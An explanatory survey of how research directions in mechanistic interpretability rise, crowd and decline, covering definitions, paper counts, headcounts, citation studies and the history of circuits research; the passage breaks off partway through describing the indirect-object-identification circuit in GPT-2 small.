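# How fast research directions in mechanistic interpretability become crowded or abandoned

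## What counts as a research direction, and how to tell that it is crowded or abandoned

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Developers choose the training process but not the procedure that the finished network follows, and they mostly do not know what that procedure is. Chris Olah, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, coined the name, which first appeared in public in 2020. A year later, Olah and colleagues, by then at the rival company Anthropic, compared the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, a comparison researchers still use.

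When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in those activations, often as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. The colour blue might be a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the causal condition that strengthening the pattern should also push the model's output towards the concept. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a textbook example, a circuit lets a model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) locate an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it.

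Researchers first hoped to identify features from single neurons, but often could not. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The favoured explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, the network has more features to represent than the layer has dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons, which causes some interference. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since a neuron can also respond to unrelated features for other reasons.

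To undo the overlap, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. One entry might be active only when the text contains a regular expression, a search pattern that programmers use. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to detect a property the researcher has chosen in advance, using examples with and without it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, trained probes to detect users who were asking for something harmful. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does. Researchers have found a vector that makes a chat model more likely to refuse requests when they add it, and less likely when they subtract it.

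A research direction is a group of projects that share a question and a method, such as training SAEs on language models. Barez and colleagues instead sort current work into six "orientations", which divide researchers by goal, so two people with opposed goals can fall under different orientations even if they train the same SAEs.

### The dispute over "mechanistic"

The name "mechanistic interpretability" is harder to define than any of the field's technical terms. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four senses in use. The narrow technical sense covers only work that discovers causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers any work produced by a particular community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language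 models.

A plain linear probe shows that the activations carry some information, but not that the model uses it. It therefore doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense, but it does in the broad technical and broad cultural senses. In the narrow cultural sense, whether it counts depends on who trained the probe. Some researchers want an even stricter rule that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this rule would exclude most early work in the field, including the work on "ABABA" heads.

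The word "mechanistic" began as a technical term and came to describe a social group for historical reasons. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and had their own track at ACL, their main conference, by 2020. Olah came from computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which show which pixels influenced a decision. Olah chose "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were being heavily criticised at the time. The study of circuits was new in vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already working on much the same questions.

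The newcomers who followed came largely from outside language processing, many drawn by the argument that advanced AI could threaten human existence and that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums, chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all for fear of speeding up AI. When they did reach academic conferences, the older community complained that they were rediscovering existing work. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Attempts to separate the two communities' work on technical grounds had little success. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher of the newer community, classed activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes) as mechanistic, but classed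 the paper he credited for the technique as non-mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the older community then took up the label anyway, because it brought students, grants and attention. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that academia has not broadly adopted the term. Barez and colleagues (2026) describe once scattered communities converging under it, though Saphra is a co-author, so their account is not fully independent of Saphra and Wiegreffe's.

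Sources define mechanistic interpretability differently, so a count of papers depends on the definition used. Barez and colleagues require both engagement with internals and causal claims, which excludes a plain probe unless someone uses it to intervene on the model. Bereska and Gavves also exclude probes, which they class as "concept-based" interpretability. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include probes but concede that the border is not always clear. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists steering vectors, SAEs and transcoders (relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer does) among the methods it covers. *Position* (2026), a survey of conference papers, classifies each paper separately by whether it is primarily about mechanistic interpretability and whether it is primarily about concept-based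 explanation, "including dictionary learning and Sparse Autoencoders". A paper on SAEs could therefore count as concept-based explanation but not as mechanistic interpretability.

Automated counts have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how authors label their work. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) assigns topics from titles and authors' keywords, so it misses circuits papers that don't use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" there and includes old-style probing papers that do. Counting papers in a single direction is safer than counting the whole field, because researchers who use a method such as the SAE seldom leave out its name.

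### Signs of crowding

A research direction is crowded when it has attracted so many people and papers that a further project adds little or duplicates another. A young direction with many open questions can absorb a lot of people without becoming crowded. The damage begins when they converge on the same few ideas. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) cites a finding that growing, denser fields in biomedicine clustered around popular treatments and mechanisms and produced publishable discoveries at a lower rate. In the worst case, which the paper calls pathological, researchers keep testing ideas that others have already found to be false but never reported as false.

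The number of papers is the easiest sign to obtain, but it leaves out work that appeared only on blogs and forums, which is most of the record for this field's early years. It also doesn't measure whether researchers believe in a direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs beat random baselines and raised doubts, yet their paper adds one to the count of SAE papers just as an enthusiastic one would. Nor does a high count show that a method has been carefully tested. SAEs had been "the hot topic" for a year and a half, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, but few papers rigorously compared them with standard baselines, the simpler methods that a new one has to beat.

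Raw counts also rise because the whole field is growing. Accepted papers at the five large conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied went from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown eightfold. The second sign is therefore a direction's share of all papers. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* for the same reason, since submissions to the arXiv preprint repository were doubling every six years. But a direction's share can fall because another topic grew rapidly, even if the direction itself is as crowded as before. The share also depends on how people count the total. *Position* has 1,978 accepted ACL papers, while Khanbayov and Kurban have at least 2,755 in every year from 2023 to 2025, presumably because they drew the boundary of the conference differently.

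Counting people comes closer to telling a newcomer how many others are trying the same thing, but author lists are a poor way to count them. Singh and colleagues found that papers from a field's earliest stage had about two authors on average and those from its last stage about 4.5, so the number of names can double with no change in the number of projects. An author list also counts a student who spent one summer on SAEs the same as someone who has worked on nothing else for three years. Where a count in full-time equivalents exists, it corrects for this.

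The last of the four signs is the spread of near-identical variants and simultaneous papers, and it is the only one that directly concerns duplication. In October 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe cited eleven follow-ups from that year to Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, but someone would have to read all eleven to say how many were redundant. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) automates part of this work by placing papers in a space according to how later research uses them and looking for pairs that are very close together. A manual check of 80 well-cited candidates found 64 simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, which leaves 34 independent ones. The method also needs citations to accumulate first, so it is not much help with a direction that is two years old. Some duplication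 is welcome, because a result is easier to trust when two groups reach it independently.

### Abandonment, absorption and delay

An announced abandonment is a public statement by a group that it is stopping or cutting back work on a direction. The clearest example in this field came in March 2025, when Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They kept SAEs as a tool, said they were not committing to giving up on them, and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in them. Such announcements need close reading because a team can cut back its own work without concluding that nobody should continue.

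When a direction is abandoned quietly, the people who began it stop publishing on it without saying why. The evidence is a gap in their publication lists, which could also mean that they changed employers, that their company stopped publishing, or that a long project is unfinished. It is safer to infer abandonment the longer the gap lasts and the more they publish on other topics.

A direction can also be absorbed, meaning that the work continues under another name, and this is easy to mistake for crowding or abandonment. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors back to the arithmetic that language researchers did on word vectors a decade earlier. Olah's label, "mechanistic interpretability", was meant to distinguish the field from gradient-based saliency, which has since returned as one of the field's tools. In such cases, counting how often each name is used would make the old direction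 look abandoned and the later work look like a new direction, though neither is quite true.

Papers on a direction also keep appearing after researchers have lost confidence in it, partly because switching is expensive. Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied how laboratories took up the theory that cancer comes from altered normal genes, and stressed that changing a commitment takes new skills, staff and equipment. By 1984, on Fujimura's account, researchers were joining mainly because so many others had. People who join for that reason arrive late, and their papers appear later still. Negative results add more papers, such as the one by Korznikov and colleagues, which appeared eleven months after DeepMind's cutback.

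Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, put the asymmetry between rise and fall into a small model. Let P be the fraction of scientists working on a topic and K the room left in it, meaning discoveries still to make and grants still to win. Then

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) and dK/dt = −sP,

where r is the rate at which people join and s the rate at which they use up the room. Early on P grows roughly as e^(rt). Late in the topic's life it shrinks roughly as e^(−st), and since s is much smaller than r, the decline is far slower than the rise. For research on fullerenes, the carbon molecules that became fashionable around 1991, a simplified version of the model gave a growth rate of 2.8 a year and a decay rate of 0.03.

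The shape probably carries over to interpretability better than the numbers do. These are physics topics with lifetimes in decades, and some, such as silicon, never declined. The model also assumes that people leave a topic because it is used up, and has no term for a topic that fails a test.

Citations may give earlier warning. Singh and colleagues found that the most cited papers in a field tend to appear before its output peaks. But they studied whole fields with at least ten years of activity, and no direction that began in 2020 is old enough yet to qualify.

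### Dates to establish for each direction

Six dates fix most of a direction's course.

- The first paper. *Early Detection of Research Trends* (2019) notes that existing methods find a topic only after researchers have named it, so the first use of a name can come well after the first use of the idea. SAEs descend from work on sparse coding in the 1990s; the date that matters is when someone first applied the method to the question at hand.
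- The first cheap public tool. In Fujimura's case biologists first recombined the DNA of two species in 1973, but the rush came only after the techniques had become standard enough for other laboratories to use. Oncogene projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health then went from 54 in 1983 to 648 in 1987.
- The start of rapid growth, preferably in share. Khanbayov and Kurban describe topics that stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three.
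- The first strong negative result, which means a fair comparison that the method loses to a simpler baseline, ideally on a practical task.
- The departure of the founders, dated by their announcement or, failing that, by their last paper on the subject.
- The latest activity, along with who produced it and whether they were extending the method or testing it.

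## Papers, people and citations across the field

The clearest yearly figures for mechanistic interpretability as a whole come from conference papers. Khanbayov and Kurban collected the 80,814 main-track papers that five large AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. They tagged 13 papers from 2023 as mechanistic interpretability, 27 from 2024 and 100 from 2025. The conferences are ACL (language processing), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (general machine learning).

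### The share of conference papers

The tags come from KeyBERT, a program that picks out key phrases. It converts a document and each candidate phrase into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the document's. An extra rule penalises phrases that nearly repeat one another, so that the tags cover different aspects of a paper. Khanbayov and Kurban then matched the phrases to a fixed vocabulary for each conference, which merges variants such as "LLM" and "large language models".

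The tags depend on authors' wording, so a group that chose the keyword "interpretability" in 2023 might choose "mechanistic interpretability" in 2025 for the same kind of study, which would raise the count without any increase in research. Relabelling probably doesn't explain most of the rise, though, because the broader topic of interpretability also grew, to 4.4 times its 2022 level, and Khanbayov and Kurban found no related topic with an offsetting decline.

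Dividing the tagged papers by all accepted papers gives the share.

| Year | Tagged papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The count of tagged papers grew from 27 in 2024 to 100 in 2025, a factor of about 3.7. The total number of papers grew from 14,399 to 19,800, a factor of about 1.375, so the tagged share grew by a factor of only about 2.7. Over the two years from 2023, the count grew by a factor of 7.7 and the share by 4.7. These ratios are based on very few papers, and six more tagged papers in 2024 would have cut the count's growth from 2024 to 2025 from a factor of 3.7 to 3.0.

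Mechanistic interpretability grew nearly twice as fast as research on language models, its main object of study, so the growth of that research could explain only part of the rise. Papers with a language-model keyword increased about fourfold, from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, while papers tagged as mechanistic interpretability went from 1.4 to 2.7 for every hundred language-model papers. Other new topics also grew quickly. Between 2024 and 2025, papers on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, went from 22 to 97, and papers on reasoning went from 47 to 216.

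Khanbayov and Kurban project that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300–500 papers a year by 2027. They argue that the pressure to understand large models will last as long as those models keep gaining in importance, so they expect a flatter and longer curve than for most fast-growing topics. Going from 100 papers to 300 in two years requires the count to multiply by 1.7 each year, and reaching 500 requires 2.2, so even the upper figure assumes much slower growth than in 2025. At those steady rates, the 2026 proceedings of the five conferences should contain about 170 to 225 tagged papers. If the count is well above that, the projection was too low, and if it is near 100, 2025 was probably a one-off jump. The projected 300–500 papers would make up 0.9–1.5% of the conferences' total in 2027 if the conferences keep growing at about 30% a year, their average since 2017.

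### Why the totals differ so much

Other sources give totals that are several times smaller or more than a hundred times larger. The smallest come from Web of Science, a subscription database of mostly journal and conference papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that searching it for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024, while "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. The counts for "mechanistic interpretability" are unreliable. An April 2025 search for that phrase found 24 papers in all, fewer than the three-year total of 35, possibly because the searches were run on different dates.

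*Unboxing the Black Box* describes two opposite errors in searches for mechanistic interpretability papers. "Exclusion" means missing papers that study a network's internals without using the name, sometimes because their authors have never heard it. "Broadness" means picking up papers from other sciences, where researchers have used mechanistic explanations for much longer. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results concerned medicine, such as a study that combined machine learning with mechanistic models of a brain cancer. Adding "machine learning" to the search removes many of these papers but also some that belong. The paper also reports a search of Scopus, a larger database, that included preprints. It charts a rise in publications since 2020 but does not give the yearly numbers.

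At the other extreme, Wang, Fang and colleagues (*Mechanist*, 2026) collected about 13,000 papers and research blogs for their AI system of the same name, which proposes and runs experiments on how models work. They therefore had good reason to include anything that might suggest a hypothesis.

Much of the gap comes from what each number counts. The 13,000 is a total for all years, while the 100 tagged papers are from 2025 alone. Wang and colleagues drew mainly on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Khanbayov and Kurban left out workshop papers, where new topics often appear first, and "Findings" papers, which natural language processing conferences publish outside their main track.

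Wang and colleagues also use a much wider definition, which includes ordinary probes and SHAP, a technique that scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. SHAP need not look inside the model, so any definition that requires engagement with internals would exclude its users. A language model assigned the labels, and three people who checked 100 randomly chosen records found over 90% accuracy. That check gives little indication of how many of the 13,000 studies would meet a stricter definition.

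Blogs and forums account for another part of the difference, and most databases don't index them. A database search can miss work such as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an April web page where the company's interpretability team published early results on how SAE training scales with computing power, along with the training recipe it was then using. The team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting and said it would probably never write papers about some of them. Anyone training SAEs that spring had reason to read the page, but a count of conference papers would not include it. Wang and colleagues did collect blogs, but mainly from Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, so posts on forums such as LessWrong are probably scarce even in the largest collection.

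The sources agree on the direction of change but not on size. Year-to-year changes within one source are informative if its method stayed the same, but subtracting one source's total from another's is meaningless.

### How many people work in the field

The Shallow Review, an annual list of research agendas in AI safety, gives rough headcounts by direction in full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time researchers as one. Gavin, an author who signed the 2023 edition with a first name only, wrote that people in the field had almost no common knowledge of what others were doing, or of what they had abandoned and why. The list was meant to help with that, but Gavin expected it to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is based on about an hour of work per entry, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*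 (2025) on about two. In both years the compilers said they were not specialists in almost any of the work and relied on public information.

The headcounts are therefore rough guesses. The table sets the nearest matching entries side by side.

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering models | about 80, marked with a question mark ("ambitious" work) | 100+ (general entry) | 100–200 ("reverse engineering") |
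| Sparse autoencoders | no figure of their own | 10–50 | 50–100 ("sparse coding") |
| Concept-based work | no estimate | 10–100 | 50–100 ("monitoring concepts") |
| Causal abstraction | no estimate | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| How structure forms in training | 10 | about 10 or more | 10–50 |

The categories changed each year, so the apparent steady growth in the figures for reverse engineering may not mean that more researchers were working on it. In 2023 the entry covered attempts to completely reconstruct a model's algorithms, circuit by circuit. The 2024 entry was a catch-all that overlapped with the rest of the interpretability section, and its compilers remarked that most such work no longer aimed at a full reconstruction. By 2025 the compilers had split the area into separate entries for narrower topics, such as comparing a model before and after further training.

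The 2024 and 2025 ranges for SAEs meet at 50, so the estimates are consistent with anything from no growth to a tenfold rise. They show no fall in 2025, when Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE work, but a single figure for the whole year would not reveal a decline that began partway through. Steering is equally hard to track. In 2023 Gavin listed it twice, with about 15 FTE for understanding models and about 20 for controlling them, and some names appear in both entries. Arb Research put it at 20–100 in 2025.

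In April 2024, Anthropic gave a lower estimate of "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. It was probably counting only salaried jobs, since the figure appeared in a note about hiring, whereas the Shallow Review includes students, academics and independent researchers. Anthropic's team had 17 people, 10 of them hired during 2023. If the estimate was about right, Anthropic had about a third of the full-time positions, and a change in its plans could have shifted a large part of the field's effort within months. Counting authors on conference papers would not have helped much in predicting such a shift.

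As early as 2023, Gavin suspected, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability had "its share of people by now". In the same remark, Gavin conceded that the field was easy to enter and had plenty of ready-made projects for beginners. Ease of entry can draw in more people than are needed to work on the open questions, but in 2023 nobody had the data to show that this had happened.

Workshop attendance is another sign of interest. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a workshop for ICML 2026, the third in a series after ones at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. Over 600 people attended the NeurIPS workshop, according to the proposal, which gives no attendance for 2024 and no submission counts for any year. That attendance is several times the number of full-time posts Anthropic had estimated 20 months earlier, but the two figures are hardly comparable,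 because someone who attends a workshop may never work on the subject. Attendance is better evidence of how many people might join the field than of how many already work in it.

### Papers by direction in 2025

The 2025 Shallow Review's website shows how many papers and posts its compilers listed under each heading. The counts below come from its page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, and the headcounts come from Arb Research.

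| Heading | Papers and posts | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | 100–200 |
| Other interpretability | 19 | 30–60 |
| Activation engineering (steering) | 15 | 20–100 |
| Learning dynamics | 14 | 10–50 |
| Representation structure and geometry | 13 | 10–50 |
| Data attribution | 12 | 30–60 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | 10–50 |
| Monitoring concepts | 11 | 50–100 |
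| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | 20–40 |
| Model diffing | 9 | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | 6 | 4 |
| Causal abstractions | 3 | 10–30 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |

Sparse coding, the heading that covers SAEs, has the most entries, with 44 out of 202. If the guesses at the number of full-time researchers are right, each produced between 0.4 and 0.9 papers on sparse coding, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 on reverse engineering. The difference could be because people can apply sparse coding quickly to one model after another. It could also be because the list covers SAEs more thoroughly than other topics, since its compilers described their work as shallow.

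The total of 202 includes some double counting. For example, a post on applications of deception probes appears under three headings. Arb Research also gives the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60 FTE for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", so adding the two estimates would probably count one group twice. The count of three papers under the pragmatic heading understates the amount of such work, because work that uses probes or steering on a practical safety problem is often listed under monitoring concepts, deception detectors or activation engineering.

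Several directions have no count of their own in any of these sources. Arb Research files Anthropic's paper on circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, under sparse coding. It has no heading for superposition, although three of the 33 titles under reverse engineering contain the word. It spreads papers on linear probes over at least three headings. Khanbayov and Kurban report figures only for mechanistic interpretability as a whole, not for directions such as circuits or SAEs. The counts by direction cover only 2025, so they show where papers were concentrated that year but not which directions were growing.

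Anyone who wants a yearly series for one direction would have to build it, and searching titles alone would miss papers. Only about half of the 44 titles under sparse coding mention SAEs by name. Some of the others are about related methods, but finding the rest would require searching abstracts as well as titles for "sparse autoencoder".

### Who cites interpretability research

Counts of papers and people cannot show whether anyone uses the results. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues examined this for language processing in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). They took every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, another large conference on language processing, and added the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers. Between March and June 2024, they also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

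Their subject, "interpretability and analysis", covers any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or function inside, so it is far broader than mechanistic interpretability. The two conferences accepted 90 such papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any subject area that had existed since 2020. Khanbayov and Kurban tagged only 13 papers at five conferences in 2023 as mechanistic interpretability. The tradition that the newer community joined was already large by then, and most of its members did not describe their papers as mechanistic.

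Average citation counts can mislead because a few papers receive most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore measured how often a randomly chosen interpretability paper had more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another subject area in the same year. In 2023, interpretability papers had more citations than machine translation papers in 57.1% of such comparisons. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability papers on this measure that year. Interpretability papers were also the second most central group in the citation network, after those on large language models. A paper is central if it often lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others.

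Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the area, but the same was true of other areas, so this is little evidence of anything specific to interpretability. The finding also depends on a classifier that predicted the subject of papers from outside the two conferences. The classifier distinguished interpretability from other subjects with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on a separate one, which is good enough to identify a broad pattern but not small differences.

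A paper may cite work it barely uses, so Mosbach and colleagues looked for signs of heavier use. They read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers from outside interpretability that, according to the search engine Semantic Scholar, drew strongly on one of the field's ten most cited papers. Over a third of them proposed a new method. But of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 28 did not draw strongly on any interpretability paper. The field's findings were feeding into new methods, but probably not driving the datasets and models that everyone else was using.

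The survey results are consistent with this. Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability research important, and 60% of those who did not work on it said it gave them ideas. Most thought progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may judge it by the average paper, while outsiders read mostly the famous ones. Most respondents were early in their careers (41% were PhD students and only five were full professors), and people who dislike interpretability may not have bothered to answer.

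Respondents gave examples of work that had influenced them by 2024, and twenty-nine papers came up more than once. Over a third analysed how models represent information, and 24% used probes. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned a lack of unified understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful in practice and that it did not improve models. Respondents made these complaints nearly a year before DeepMind cut back its SAE research.

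This evidence covers only past years, and even for those years it leaves out much of mechanistic interpretability. The initial set of papers excludes ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, blogs and forums, and even the BlackboxNLP workshop. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work for this reason. Most work on SAEs in language models also came too late to collect many citations by 2023.

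All citation counts lag behind research activity. Before a paper can gain a citation, someone has to read it, carry out a project that uses it, write up the result and, for a conference paper, get it through review. A direction that began early in 2025 may therefore have hundreds of people working on it but few citations at the end of the year. Citations can also keep accumulating for years after people stop joining a direction, because later authors still mention it as background. Mosbach and colleagues found that background was the most common reason for citing the influential interpretability papers they examined.

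The delay is also getting shorter. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that knowledge was spreading much faster than before. This makes it harder to compare the landmark papers of different directions. A paper from 2021 has had four more years to collect citations than one from 2025, so a fair comparison would count citations to both at the same age. Even then the newer paper has an advantage, because more papers are being published that could cite it. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban followed accepted 7,875 papers in 2021 and two and a half times as many in 2025.

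## Circuits in image models and small language models

Research on circuits began with an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published on 10 March 2020, proposed studying a network one neuron and one connection at a time, much as biologists study cells under a microscope. All six authors worked at OpenAI. The essay opened a series called the Circuits thread in Distill, a volunteer-run online journal of interactive articles. The main subject was InceptionV1, a vision model from 2014 with around 10,000 neurons. Distill invited short articles on individual circuits, in the hope that contributors could together work through the whole model neuron by neuron.

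### Three claims and the curve detector

Olah and colleagues made three claims and called all of them speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of a neural network and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

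A single circuit is worth more if universality holds, because researchers can then catalogue features once and reuse the catalogue. If universality is mostly false, they have to start again with every important model, including each replacement. Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several vision models.

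A curve detector is a neuron that responds to a curved edge with a particular orientation and a radius of about 60 pixels. Other neurons in the same family respond to other orientations, and together they cover the full 360 degrees.

1. An earlier layer contains cruder detectors for lines and curves.
2. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to the later neuron. A positive weight means that the early detector excites the later neuron when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.
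3. Where the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the shape of the curve. The later neuron is therefore checking for a short matching piece of curve at each point along an arc.
4. Where the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response.
5. The next layer combines curve detectors into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

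Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Some came from visual neuroscience, such as rotating an image and watching one neuron stop firing as the next in the family starts. The most demanding was to build the circuit by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (January 2021), using the algorithm they had read from the weights. Their artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the natural ones did, across a range of sizes and orientations. They probably would not have managed this if they had misunderstood the algorithm. The result is weaker evidence that the explanation is complete, since the real circuit also has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

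Curves are a favourable case. The thread also described a more elaborate circuit for dog heads, in which two mirrored pathways handle heads facing left and right, inhibit each other, and feed into neurons that respond to both. But some neurons responded to several unrelated things, which made them much harder to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for their programme, and studying such neurons later became a research direction of its own.

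### What happened after Distill paused

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index of its interpretability team's work, dates the Distill series from March 2020 to April 2021. The series reached nine articles. It attracted plenty of outside interest, and by January 2021 more than 600 people had joined the chat server where its authors organised the work.

On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced that the journal would stop for a year, possibly for good. Its editors were burnt out, having often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article, and they no longer thought that running a journal was the best way to encourage this kind of writing. None of their reasons concerned circuits, and they said that existing threads could continue, so the announcement did not end the research. The circuits thread ended without an announcement, and its page still includes the line "expect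 more articles on this topic".

Olah had moved on to language models at Anthropic by the end of 2021, but not everyone in the group did. Of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, only Olah is among the 25 who wrote Anthropic's first paper on language-model circuits.

Some researchers continued to study image models. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the Distill articles as a template and extracted circuits by pruning, or removing the parts of the network that a chosen feature does not need. Later researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors, some of which filled gaps in the original family. A team at Anthropic tried to understand small networks that classify handwritten digits, but reported that this was harder than expected and that it eventually switched to language models. The company's index lists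 a short note on visual features as late as October 2025. Vision work continues in scattered papers like these, but no group seems to have taken over the plan to explain all of InceptionV1.

### Attention-only models and induction heads

When researchers moved to language models, they started again with much simpler networks. A transformer, the design behind modern language models, alternates layers of attention heads with MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 22 December 2021) analysed models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 of each.

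Their method relies on the fact that each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. Because everything adds, one can multiply out a small model into a sum of separate paths from input to output and study each path alone. For one attention head, the output is

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

Here x holds the vectors for all positions. The pattern A, which depends on the matrices W_Q and W_K, determines which positions the head reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies from them. Researchers can study these two operations separately.

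A model with no attention layers can only learn which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use an earlier word to adjust its prediction. With two layers, heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first, which makes possible the induction heads behind the "ABABA" example. A head in the first layer records the preceding word at each position. At the second A, a head in a later layer finds a position whose record contains A and copies the word at that position, B.

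On 8 March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which examined whether the same mechanism matters in larger models. Language models predict words late in a text better than early ones, because they can use what came before. The researchers measured this improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens (words or pieces of words) in 34 models, and removed attention heads in more than 50,000 tests. The improvement appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too.

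Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models. Critics have since objected that the simple copying algorithm describes only a small part of what these heads do, even in tiny models.

MLP layers were a bigger obstacle. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had made much less progress on MLPs and called this a major weakness. Anthropic's next papers, in June and September 2022, were about making neurons easier to interpret and about superposition. The company never announced that it was setting attention circuits aside, but apart from brief updates, its index lists no further work devoted to attention until April 2025.

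### One sentence through GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model came from outside Anthropic. In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Interpretability in the Wild*. It explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is known as indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object. GPT-2 small is a small but real language model, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

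The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. On the example sentence they do roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads supply the same information by another route. Previous token heads have already marked the word "went" as coming after "John", so the induction heads can find it.
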